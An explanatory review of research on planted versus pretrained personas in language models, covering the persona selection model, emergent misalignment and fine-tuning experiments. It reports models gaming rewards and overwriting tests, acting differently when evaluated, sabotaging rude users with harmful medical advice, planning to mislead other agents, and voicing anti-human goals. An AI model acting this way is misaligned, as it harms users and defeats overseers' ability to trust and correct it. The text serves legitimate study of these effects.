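# Do characters planted by fine-tuning resemble the personas a language model learns in pretraining?

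## The two kinds of character and the argument that links them

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can write in the voices of many speakers. In research on these models, a persona is a set of traits, values and style that stays the same across one speaker's texts and that a model can represent and imitate. Persona explanations attribute a chatbot's behavior to the persona it is imitating at the time. Researchers test these explanations by inventing a character, writing a small body of text about it, training an existing model on that text and checking whether the model takes on the character. The results also bear on a larger claim about the characters that models absorb from ordinary web text, where no researcher chooses the traits. How much evidence they provide about those characters depends on how alike the two kinds of character are.

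### Stages of training

Developers build a chat assistant in stages, of which pretraining is the first and by far the largest. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of mostly web text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and it only continues documents. It can serve as a crude assistant if the document looks like a transcript of a conversation with one. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay for Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives an example from 2021 in which the prompt contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant and the base model continued the pattern.

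In post-training, developers train the base model on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", adjusting its parameters to make helpful and accurate answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. The Assistant is the character that the resulting chat-tuned model speaks as by default.

Fine-tuning here means further training an existing model on a comparatively small dataset. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained a research model of 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 500 billion tokens. One of the fine-tuning sets in *Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of invented characters by the research group Truthful AI, held 8,000 short stories, or about 5.5 million tokens. The pretraining set was roughly 90,000 times larger.

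### Pretrained personas and planted characters

Minder and colleagues define a persona as the underlying characteristics that persist across the documents a speaker produces. Someone may write stiffly at work and loosely to friends and still have a single persona, because the way they respond to each situation stays constant.

The definition also suggests why a model would learn personas. Training on next-token prediction favours anything that makes text easier to predict, and knowing who is speaking helps a lot. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with a few lines of fiction that the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to write. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it too, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To produce that ending, a model has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda does not know. It remains a hypothesis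 that models learn to simulate whole personas in this way, and Minder and colleagues treat it as one.

A pretrained persona is one that the model learned from its pretraining text, without an experimenter deciding what the persona contains. For example, a model learns about Hamlet from the play and from other text about him on the web, including criticism, school essays and jokes. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the essay for general readers, uses Hamlet to show that one can sensibly discuss a fictional character's goals and beliefs.

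Many pretrained characters are less definite than Hamlet. An archetype is a loose type of character, spread over many texts that partly contradict one another. The one that comes up most often in this research is the rogue AI of science fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a passage of private reasoning for the model Claude Opus 4, stopping where it mentioned a secret goal the model should not reveal. The model continued the passage by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock motive in stories of AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training taught this goal, and trace it to the AI characters in the pretraining text.

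A planted character is an invented character whose traits the experimenter chose and taught to a model by fine-tuning it on a small corpus. The simplest example is Pangolin, a fictitious chatbot that answers in German. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) taught Pangolin to GPT-3, a base model, through written descriptions alone. Pangolin has only this one habit and a fictitious maker, Latent AI. The characters in *Story Imprinting* are more detailed and were taught mostly to chat-tuned models. In one set of stories, they are friendly human advisers who slip harmful suggestions into their advice once somebody insults them.

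Experimenters plant characters because it gives them control. Nobody can list every passage about Hamlet in a model's training data, but the people who wrote the Pangolin corpus know every sentence in it. Experimenters can also pick a trait so odd that it is very unlikely to have come from anywhere else. In another set of the Truthful AI stories, a character starts talking about bees whenever someone says "don't". If a chatbot later does the same, it almost certainly learned the habit from those stories.

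### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues published the best-known persona explanation in February 2026. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't claim to have originated the idea, which had circulated for years. They set out to name it and collect the evidence.

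The formal statement in *the persona selection model* has four parts. First, pretraining leaves the model with a probability distribution over personas, and with it a range of hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Second, each later training example, a prompt *x* with a response *y*, acts as evidence. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer *x* with *y* gain weight, and the others lose it. Third, the result is still a distribution, so the content of a conversation can shift which version of the Assistant appears. Fourth, the traits of that Assistant are a key determinant of how the whole system behaves.

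Marks and colleagues put this in words and liken the process to Bayesian updating. In symbols, for a candidate persona *h*, it would read:

P(*h* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*h*) × P(*y* | *x*, *h*)

P(*h*) is how probable the persona was before fine-tuning, which comes from pretraining. The other term is how readily such a persona would give the response. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a malicious author starts with a probability of one in a thousand and is fifty times as likely as anyone else to write a certain kind of insecure code. One example of such code raises the probability of malice to about 5%, and a second, independent example raises it to about 71%. A few thousand examples could therefore make a rare persona the most probable one. But if everyone else writes such code just as readily, the examples don't change the probability. The result depends heavily on these ratios, and Marks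 and colleagues base them on ordinary judgement about people, not on measurement.

This leads to the prediction that training a model to say y in response to x will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say it, including in matters the example never touched. In one case they cite, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began answering unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, stating for instance that the United States has 38 states. This fits the prediction, since a speaker who uses the old names is more likely than most to belong to that century.

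Under the hypothesis, a model may still learn new skills in post-training, the Assistant may differ from one context to another, the model may sometimes drop out of character, and understanding the Assistant may not be enough to explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues also discuss a stricter view, that fine-tuning is simply conditioning of the base model's predictions, and consider it somewhat too strong for the evidence. Given these qualifications, a single strange answer from a chatbot can hardly refute persona selection. The most testable part of the hypothesis is its prediction about how training generalises.

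### Emergent misalignment

Persona explanations of ordinary fine-tuning mainly address emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming answers that contained security holes. In reply to questions unrelated to programming, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a wider set of 48. Domingues and colleagues count only harm that appears outside the subject of the training data and does not come from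 a general loss of competence, so a model that has learned to give bad medical advice does not qualify merely by giving more of it. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect with wrong advice on eight subjects other than code, among them health, law and car maintenance.

Persona selection offers a simple account of this. Someone who adds security holes to code unasked is probably not a conscientious assistant, and may well be malicious, subversive or just sarcastic. On this account, training on such code shifts the Assistant towards people of that kind, who also behave badly on other subjects. This would also explain why explicitly asking for insecure code in the training prompts prevents the broad misalignment, since writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character.

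Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found a pattern that was stronger in the misaligned models and named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misbehaviour. According to Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a leading account of the mechanism is that fine-tuning amplifies such features, which the model already has from pretraining. Domingues and colleagues, however, regard this explanation as contested.

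### From planted characters to ordinary fine-tuning

Marks and colleagues use planted characters in their case for persona selection. As part of their evidence on generalisation, they cite two experiments in which models acted on written descriptions. One is Pangolin. In the other, from 2025, Hua and colleagues trained the chat-tuned model Llama Nemotron on documents that described it as adding type hints (labels for the kind of data a piece of code expects) to its Python code only when someone is evaluating it. Afterwards, the model added type hints when the prompt announced or implied an evaluation.

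Marks and colleagues argue that statements about a character can change what a model does because post-training is only one way of supplying evidence about the Assistant. Developers can also teach the model facts about the Assistant directly, just as it learns facts about the world in pretraining, and those facts then affect how it plays the role. Marks and colleagues offer this similarity between fine-tuning on statements and pretraining as a natural reading of the results, and cite no experiment that compares the two. The reading fits the Pangolin case less well than the Llama Nemotron case, because GPT-3 as a base model had no Assistant to learn about, and Pangolin was a separate chatbot that the prompt had to name or describe.

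Marks and colleagues do not spell out how one gets from results like these to emergent misalignment. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. A model that has learned about a planted character shows the character's other traits when it gets one of them as a cue.
2. It does so because it has stored a character and selected it.
3. Models store and select pretrained personas in the same way, in the respects that matter.
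4. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies a comparable cue.

If all four hold, persona selection explains the broad effects of ordinary fine-tuning.

Premise 1 is only about behaviour. Suppose a corpus describes a woman who collects maps, hates small talk and distrusts doctors. An experimenter gives the model only the love of maps, then checks whether it also shows distrust of doctors. Pangolin supports a weaker version of this, because the cue there was the chatbot's name or its maker, neither of which is a character trait.

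Premise 2 concerns why the model behaves as it does, and the same behaviour may have more than one explanation. In the Truthful AI stories, a helpful type of character talked about bees, and a dismissive type talked about crows in the same circumstances. After training, the Assistant talked about bees in about 50% of test conversations and about crows in about 10%. That looks like the model selecting the persona that fits the Assistant best. However, *Story Imprinting* argues that these results complicate the persona selection model, because third-person stories about humans provide no direct evidence of what the Assistant is like, and a compulsion to mention bees is unlikely to belong to any coherent persona from pretraining. The paper suggests instead that the model's internal state in a chat is similar enough to its state at the same point in the stories to trigger the same continuation.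 If so, the model has learned a link between a kind of situation and a response, and need not have stored a character as a unit.

Premise 3 extends the argument from characters planted by fine-tuning to personas learned in pretraining. It requires that a cue bring up the rest of a pretrained persona as it does the rest of a planted character, and that the same kind of evidence determine which persona the model adopts. The two kinds of character can differ in other ways. Neither the Pangolin result nor the Llama Nemotron result tests this premise directly, because in both cases the researchers wrote the facts that the model later used.

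In a planted-character experiment, someone wrote the link between cue and character into the corpus. Nobody wrote documents for GPT-4o linking insecure code to a wish to harm humanity, so any such link has to come from pretraining, and the 6,000 coding answers have to activate it. Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of how training on a narrow task changes behaviour more broadly. On the inference account, the model treats the bad examples as evidence about their author and revises its picture of that author, which it uses everywhere. On the accumulation account, the parameter changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. Premise 4 depends on something like the inference account.

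The evidence on this point is mixed. In favour of inference, Betley and colleagues found that the broad misalignment largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. But when Nadaf fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the insecure-code versions gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and the security-course versions 4.5 to 8.0%, which is, if anything, the opposite of what inference predicts. The first step of training did show a small difference in the expected direction. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test question lay from the training data in the base model's internal representation. They found that nearer questions drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset. They conclude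 that the effect is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

If one of the four premises were false, planted characters would add little to the evidence for persona selection, but persona selection could still be true. The steering experiments of Wang and colleagues, for example, support a persona explanation of emergent misalignment without any planted character.

### Three kinds of validity

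Other experimental sciences have terms for the ways such an inference can fail, and *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the training of large models. Internal validity is how well an experiment shows that the treatment caused the outcome. Construct validity is how well the treatment and the measurement represent the things named in the research question. External validity is how well a result holds outside the experiment's setting.

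Internal validity matters for premise 1 because the text about the character has to be what produced the traits. One experiment in *Story Imprinting* shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead on this point. Characters with ties to elite universities argued for protecting future generations, and characters from less prestigious ones argued for helping people alive today. After fine-tuning on these stories, GPT-4.1 preferred a future-focused charity 71.8% of the time, up from 16.3%. Nearly all of that rise came from training on stories of this sort, since a control version in which university and opinion had no connection reached 69.2%. The characters did have an influence, because the figure fell to 44.8% when the researchers swapped the two groups' opinions.

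Testing premise 2 raises a question of construct validity. Under premise 2, the model has selected a stored character, but the experimenter observes only a trait in the model's answers. The trait is a good measure of the selected character only if simpler processes, such as a learned link between a situation and a response, would not produce the same answers.

Premise 3 moves from planted to pretrained characters, and premise 4 moves from an experimenter's cue to an ordinary dataset. Both steps raise questions of external validity. König and colleagues would put part of the difficulty under construct validity instead, because a researcher who fine-tunes a model to learn about pretraining has replaced the treatment of interest with a cheaper one. They describe a case where this substitution misled people. Privacy research often uses fine-tuning to estimate how much private text a model will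 leak after pretraining. These estimates tend to be too high, because fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times, which increases leakage, whereas a model typically forgets examples it saw only once, early in pretraining.

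## How planted-character experiments work and what they found

The first planted-character experiment, in 2023, barely worked. Later ones have changed how models treat rude users, which tasks they prefer and how often they cheat.

### The procedure

Experimenters first choose a trait to plant. Odd traits, such as the talk about bees, are the most useful, because only the corpus could have taught them. Cheating on tasks is less useful, because models already do it sometimes. Two of Anthropic's pretrained models cheated on 4 to 5% of one set of test tasks before they had seen any documents written to teach them about cheating. An experimenter who plants that trait can only look for a change in the rate, and then has to show that fine-tuning on other, similar text would not have changed it as much.

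Because experimenters know the whole corpus, they can also repeat the training with the traits swapped, which nobody could do for a character learned in pretraining, such as Hamlet. For the bees experiment in *Story Imprinting*, the Truthful AI researchers made a second set of stories in which the friendly characters talked about crows and the dismissive ones about bees. They averaged the results over both versions, so a general tendency to talk about bees can't explain why the Assistant followed the friendly characters more often.

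A language model, the generator, usually writes the corpus because the method needs hundreds or thousands of different texts. For each story, the Truthful AI researchers prompted their generator first for a dialogue between two people and then for narration around it. This let them change the narration while keeping the dialogue the same.

The next step is to check for leaks. If a description of the German-speaking Pangolin included a sample answer in German, the model could copy the sample without using the description. Berglund and colleagues therefore read through their generated descriptions to make sure none contained an example. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) did the same in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, which planted Pangolin in the chat-tuned GPT-4o. Stories are meant to show the behaviour, so researchers who use them have to keep something else out of the corpus, such as the topics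 of the test conversations or any open statement of the trait.

Experimenters can fine-tune the model on the corpus as plain documents, as in pretraining, or as chat. In the chat version of the Truthful AI stories, the user asks for a story and the Assistant replies with the whole text, so the Assistant is the story's author rather than a character in it. Because results vary from run to run, experimenters often repeat the training with several random seeds.

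To test the model, the experimenter gives it a cue and records its response. The cue may be the character's name, some of its other traits, or the kind of situation that brings out the character's habit. If the model shows the trait when the prompt doesn't mention it, the model has used something it learned in training, which is called out-of-context inference.

Finally, these experiments need controls, and the charity experiment showed that comparing with the original model isn't enough. A better control is a corpus of the same kind without the trait, or with the opposite one. For *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) started from 1,625 scenarios in which people use chatbots for various tasks. They generated every document in four versions, each giving the users a different main motive: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just getting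 the task done. They then trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on the 12,358 documents in each version. The tasks and genres were the same in all four versions, so differences between the copies most likely come from the motives.

The experiments use three kinds of corpus: descriptions of a character, documents about how AI systems behave, and stories in which a character acts.

### Descriptions of a character

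Berglund and colleagues invented seven chatbots, including Pangolin, that each perform one task. For example, Albatross answers incorrectly, Aardvark gives a country's telephone code, and Quokka replies to everything with the same sentence about being helpful, harmless and honest. In their first attempt, the researchers fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on 300 copies of a one-sentence description of each chatbot. Then they asked the model 100 questions per chatbot, giving the chatbot's name with each question, and counted how often the answer suited that chatbot. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring.

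They then used ChatGPT to reword each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and accuracy rose to 17%. To test whether the rewording caused the increase, they kept the training set the same size and varied the share of reworded descriptions. With no rewording, accuracy was about zero, even though the training set also contained worked examples from three additional chatbots that were not part of the test. Rewording a tenth of the descriptions was enough to raise accuracy clearly above the untrained model's. Berglund and colleagues had expected rewording to help somewhat, since pretraining text also states the same fact in many ways, but they did not explain why it matters so much.

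Worked examples helped once the descriptions varied. With both varied descriptions and worked examples, the largest GPT-3 scored 37% under one wording of the test prompt and between 5% and 42% under others.

Scores in this version of the test varied widely between chatbots around the 37% average. The model played Quokka perfectly and gave the right telephone code 60% of the time. It was also supposed to answer in German as Pangolin, the best-known example of a planted character, but never did.

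Pangolin's success came in a harder version, where the prompt gave only an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant". Some training texts linked the alias to Pangolin and others linked Pangolin to German, so the model had to combine the two. The best model, LLaMA-13B, scored only 9% across all seven chatbots. But results depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Under one wording, GPT-3 models answered most questions in German, though that prompt mentioned neither German nor Pangolin. Berglund and colleagues argue that only out-of-context inference can explain this.

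Berglund and colleagues also asked models to recall the descriptions without acting on them, and even the smallest models did about as well as possible. So a model can learn what a character is like and still not behave like it when prompted with its name. All seven tasks were also familiar to GPT-3 from pretraining. For example, it already knew German before the fine-tuning corpus taught it that Pangolin answers in German.

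Berglund and colleagues tried to bring the experiment closer to pretraining by mixing the descriptions with ordinary web text. Accuracy fell only modestly, even when web text made up as much as 80% of the training set. They still see big differences between this set-up and real pretraining, where a single fact is a much smaller share of the text.

Descriptions can also influence what a model learns later. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the chatbot texts and then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever answers earn a reward. The models had to write film reviews in reply to an English prompt. A positive review earned up to one point and any answer in German earned ten, though the prompt did not mention German. After 500 training steps, the models fine-tuned on the Pangolin texts answered in German 88% of the time. Control models, whose corpus lacked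 those texts, never earned the bonus. So the description led the models to try answering in German, and the reward then reinforced that behaviour.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Synthetic document fine-tuning extends this approach from single sentences to whole documents. The generator writes many texts, such as news articles, research papers and forum threads, that all present a chosen claim as true, and the experimenter fine-tunes a model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) report in *Believe It or Not* that the method often, but not always, makes a model believe the claim. In the experiments relevant to personas, the claim is usually about the model itself.

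The type-hint experiment by Hua and colleagues, described earlier, is of this kind. Besides the claim about type hints, the documents stated that a particular cue always means an evaluation. Hua and colleagues then trained the model to use type hints in evaluations, so the finished model's behaviour can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

Hu, Wright and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents about a fictional Claude. In one set, Claude follows the user's intent and never reward hacks, while in the other it wants to maximise its reward and reward hacks whenever it can. The documents discuss reward hacking without demonstrating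 it, and both sets use related vocabulary about equally often. Any difference between models trained on the two sets should therefore come from the documents' claims about Claude, not their topic.

These corpora are large for fine-tuning, at 92.3 million tokens for the well-behaved Claude and 149.9 million for the reward hacker. Even the smaller one is about 17 times the size of the 8,000-story set from Truthful AI. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on each corpus for three passes, then gave them tasks that invite cheating. One task was to write a persuasive phone review, and a model cheated if it played down the phone's reported faults. The prompt also included a few examples of honest work.

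The largest model cheated on 4.7% of the tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents about the reward hacker, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents about the honest Claude instead. In a separate model, a pretrained version of Anthropic's small model Haiku, the rate was 4.1% before training, 7.2% after the reward hacker documents, and 2.9% after the honest Claude documents. However, one smaller model did not cheat more after the reward hacker documents, and another did not cheat less after the honest Claude documents. The scoring was also loose, since some criteria, such as whether a text uses pretentious language, can count against an honest answer.

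The written reasoning gives clearer evidence. Before answering, the models wrote notes on a scratchpad that the prompt described as private. For the largest model, the share of notes in which it reasoned about maximising reward rose from 0.5% to 7.3% after training on the documents about the reward hacker. It also rose to 2.2% after training on those about the honest Claude, probably because some of them explained that following the user's intent is the best way to earn reward. If so, the model picked up a theme from the documents as well as the character's conduct.

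The documents also affected other behaviour. Hu and colleagues gave the Haiku models a little more training in answer format and then tested them on political questions. Models trained on the reward-hacking documents tailored their answers more to the user's stated politics, and those trained on the opposite documents did so less. Attempts to overwrite the tests for a programming task rose from 0.02% to 0.09% after training on the reward-hacking documents. More realistic post-training brought these attempts back to about zero and removed almost all of the increase in deception, but some smaller effects on cheating and flattery remained.

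Kumar and colleagues found that training documents can change a model's behaviour even when they aren't about AI systems. Their documents described people who use chatbots, and a model trained on documents about exploitative users began to act exploitatively itself. In a simulation, five agents shared a resource that would run out if they took too much. When one of the five was this model and the other four were ordinary, all 15 groups exhausted the resource within a year. In every run, the exploitative agent privately planned in the first month to mislead the others. When that agent was instead trained on documents about helpful users, 14 of the 15 groups made the resource last the year.

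The model may have done this because it learned to expect exploitation and acted first, or because it took on the character of the users in the documents. A trust game supports the first explanation. The model could send up to $10 to a partner, who would receive triple the amount and could keep all of it. It sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of keeping the money, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so it was wary of people in particular and not just reluctant to part with money. The plan to mislead the other agents, however, looks more like something the exploitative users would do. These two effects are hard to separate in a corpus about other people, and the same ambiguity could arise with pretraining text, most of which is also about other people.

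Documents can also shape the results of later training, as the Pangolin descriptions did. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their "model spec", a statement of how a model should behave. Models given identical fine-tuning afterwards could end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

### Stories that show a character

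The Truthful AI stories are short scenes in which one person helps another, and none includes an AI system. In the sabotage experiment, the helper gives good advice until the other person insults them, then gives subtly harmful advice. In benign stories, nobody is rude and the advice stays good.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 6,000 stories, of which none, 100 or 2,000 contained sabotage. They tested each trained model with Bloom, an automated tool in which a second language model plays the user, here without knowing what behaviour was being tested. The stories dealt with everyday topics like travel planning and cooking. The test conversations had higher stakes than anything in the stories, and covered matters such as insulin doses, mortgage payments and a tripping circuit breaker. Each trained model had 720 conversations with polite users and 720 with users who insulted it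 once.

After fine-tuning on a set of stories that included 100 about sabotage, fewer than 2% of the total, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with rude users and in none with polite users. The rate with rude users was 0.9% after fine-tuning on benign stories only, and 0.3% without any fine-tuning. So the model had learned the condition as well as the behaviour. In a replication with Kimi-K2.6, a chat-tuned model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the rate with rude users was 18.6% after 100 sabotage stories and 59.9% after 2,000. Kimi-K2.6's rate after benign stories only was 5.0%, which was higher than GPT-4.1's.

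In some of these cases, GPT-4.1 may have backed down from a safe recommendation because an angry user appeared to reject it. The sabotage stories could have made the model more inclined to placate users without teaching it to harm them. To test this, the researchers wrote fixed messages in which the insult had nothing to do with the advice. In one, the user mentions a serious reaction to the painkiller naproxen, asks about Thai food, insults the Assistant's writing style and then asks whether to take acetaminophen or ibuprofen for a headache. Ibuprofen is the dangerous choice because it is related to naproxen.

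On four such questions, GPT-4.1 trained on 2,000 sabotage stories recommended the unsafe option to rude users between 8.4% and 64.4% of the time, which is hard to explain as placating. The version trained on 100 stories stayed near zero, so the widely quoted 16% is less well supported than the results for 2,000 stories. Kimi-K2.6 showed the effect on these questions after 100 stories, at rates of 3.2% to 21.5%, but on the painkiller question it also gave unsafe advice 12.6% of the time after training on benign stories alone.

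#### Preferences conveyed by body language

The sabotage stories show the behaviour that the Assistant later adopts. In another experiment, the researchers removed that direct link. Their characters gave competent help with both spreadsheets and emotional support, and only the narration hinted at how they felt. For example, a helper's fingers might pause over the keyboard when somebody asked about formulas. The researchers discarded any story in which either of two language models found an open statement of preference.

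They then fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 of these stories and asked it which of two tasks it would prefer. It chose the spreadsheet task with a probability of 66% after stories whose helpers seemed to like spreadsheets, 43% after neutral narration, and 16% after stories whose helpers seemed to dislike them. The difference carried over to tasks not in the stories. The model trained on helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets preferred logic puzzles to recommending comforting books and films 61% of the time, compared with 32% for the model trained on helpers who seemed to dislike them.

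No character in these stories chooses between two tasks, so the model can't have copied the choice. It must have learned something more general from the body language, such as a liking for analytical work. The neutral control matters because, when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1, the neutral stories alone pushed the model substantially away from spreadsheets. The researchers did not investigate why.

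#### The affinity effect

The bees-and-crows experiment tested which characters a model imitates when several are available. Each training set had 8,000 stories, half about a helpful, polite character and half about a rival who reacted to the same trigger with a different habit. In all five pairings, the Assistant adopted the habit of the more Assistant-like character more often, a pattern the researchers call the affinity effect. The effect was strongest against the dismissive rival described earlier. When the rival was just as polite but asked for help instead of giving it, the rates were closer, at about 30% for the helpful character's habit and 20% for the rival's.

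The models had also learned the dismissive rival's habit. When the researchers instructed the same fine-tuned models to be dismissive, the models switched to the rival's animal. Instructions to act as a saboteur or a peer had weaker effects and mostly just suppressed the helpful character's habit.

Another experiment gradually increased the model's resemblance to the rival. This rival was also helpful, but it was sarcastic, used numbered lists and ended every reply with a sentence in French. The researchers told the model to adopt these features one at a time, in two different orders. As they added features, the model used the rival's animal more and the ordinary helper's less, and with two of the three features it already used the rival's more often. Of the experiments here, this one comes closest to testing premise 1, that a model shows a planted character's other traits when given one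 of them as a cue. Sarcasm and numbered lists are connected with bees only because the stories gave them to the same character.

Friendly and dismissive characters may differ in unintended ways, such as how much they talk. The researchers avoided this problem in a test of university affiliation. They wrote each story with a placeholder on the character's mug or sweatshirt, then filled in the name of an elite or a less prestigious university. When someone said they were confused, characters from one group began mentioning otters and those from the other began mentioning octopuses. GPT-4.1 adopted the elite characters' animal in 49.6% of conversations and the other group's in 21.7%. Because only the university names differed, they must have caused the gap.

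#### Base models and plain documents

In most of these experiments, the stories were in chat format and the model already had an Assistant. In one run, the researchers instead used a base model without an Assistant, DeepSeek-V3.1 Base, and trained it on the same rival stories as plain documents. To test it, they opened the prompt with sample dialogues, some featuring a helpful assistant and others featuring Fred, an irritable friend who would rather be watching television.

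The helpful assistant took up the helper's habit more often than the rival's in all five pairings. Fred tended to take up the habits of the sarcastic and dismissive characters, but he still favoured the helper's habit over those of the peer and the person asking for help. The effect therefore doesn't depend on chat format or on a ready-made Assistant. The run changed both the model and the format, so it can't isolate the effect of format.

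When the researchers mixed the stories with text that resembled a pretraining corpus, much less of the behaviour carried over. In other tests, simple triggered habits had survived being mixed with ordinary chat data. The result for the base model matters more for the comparison with pretrained personas, because any one character makes up a tiny share of a real pretraining corpus.

The table gives the main results. Each experiment had its own test and scoring, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

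| Experiment | Model | Corpus size | Format | Cue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berglund and colleagues | GPT-3, base model | 300 reworded descriptions for each of 7 chatbots | Short descriptions | Chatbot's name | 17% correct; 2% before training |
| Hu and colleagues | Largest pretrained model in the study | 149.9 million tokens (reward hacker) or 92.3 million (honest Claude) | Documents about Claude | Tasks that tempt a model to cheat | 9.1% or 3.5% cheating; 4.7% before training |
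| Kumar and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 12,358 documents per version | Documents about chatbot users | A shared resource | No group of 15 lasted with an "exploitative" agent; 14 did with a "helpful" one |
| *Story Imprinting*, sabotage | GPT-4.1 | 6,000 stories, 100 with sabotage | Stories in chat format | An insult | 16% harmful advice; 0.9% after benign stories |
| *Story Imprinting*, preferences | Kimi-K2.6 | 4,000 stories | Stories in chat format | A choice of two tasks | 66% chose spreadsheets after "likes" stories; 16% after "dislikes" |
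| *Story Imprinting*, universities | GPT-4.1 | 7,216 stories | Stories in chat format | User is confused | 49.6% took the elite characters' habit; 21.7% the others' |
| *Story Imprinting*, base model | DeepSeek-V3.1 Base | 8,000 stories | Stories as plain documents | Sample dialogues, then "don't" | Helpful persona favoured the helper's habit in all 5 pairings |

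## Reverse questions and rewording: the limits of facts learned by fine-tuning

A model can often use a fact it learned by fine-tuning only in the order the training text gave it. After training on "A is B", it can usually produce B when given A, but often can't produce A when given B. Researchers call this failure the reversal curse. Most descriptions of planted characters give the name first and then the behaviour, whereas persona selection requires a model to get from a behaviour to a character. The curse is therefore relevant to premise 1, that a model given one of a planted character's traits will show the others.

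### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested this with invented celebrities. GPT-4 made up pairs of names and descriptions, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about 30 people whose names always came before their descriptions and 30 others whose descriptions came first, with 30 wordings per person. They also included some people whose names and descriptions appeared in both orders, to help the model learn that such statements can be reversed.

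When the questions kept the training order, the largest GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the questions reversed the order, it scored 0.0% on names and 0.1% on descriptions, and it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name. Larger models and a dataset of 40,000 documents made no difference.

Another of their experiments is closer to a planted character, because it tested what a model does and not only what it can recall. They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions that paired particular questions with the answers to use. The models followed more than 80% of the instructions that gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% of those that gave the answer first, which was probably chance.

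Berglund and colleagues only sketch an explanation. Training on "A is B" adjusts the model to predict B better after reading A, which may attach information about B to the model's representation of A. The model does not have to predict A from B in that training step, so nothing in the step attaches information about A to its representation of B.

The problem also appears with facts from the web. GPT-4 could name a parent of a famous person 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 pairs of parent and child. It could name the child when given the parent in only 33% of those pairs. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This test is less direct, because the researchers could not see GPT-4's training data and OpenAI may have trained the model to withhold personal information. However, Llama base models, which had no such training, showed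 the same gap.

### Current models and remedies

The gap for web facts has since become much smaller. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first checked whether a model had stored a fact by asking it to complete the original passage or answer a question at the same point in the text. Then they asked about the fact in both directions. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the original direction and 74% of reverse questions. When it could reason before answering, the gap fell from 9 points to 2.

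Facts newly learned by fine-tuning remain much harder to reverse. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the invented-celebrity test with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed to name people from their descriptions even with 16 attempts per question. Training it with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering helped somewhat.

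The model's written reasoning shows how it answered reverse questions. When asked for a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the people it remembered, including an architect and a hoverboard racer, and compared each one's description with the question. This let it recall each fact in the direction it had learned, from name to description. The method fails if the model never recalls the right name or gets a comparison wrong. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed low, well below its accuracy with all the facts in the prompt.

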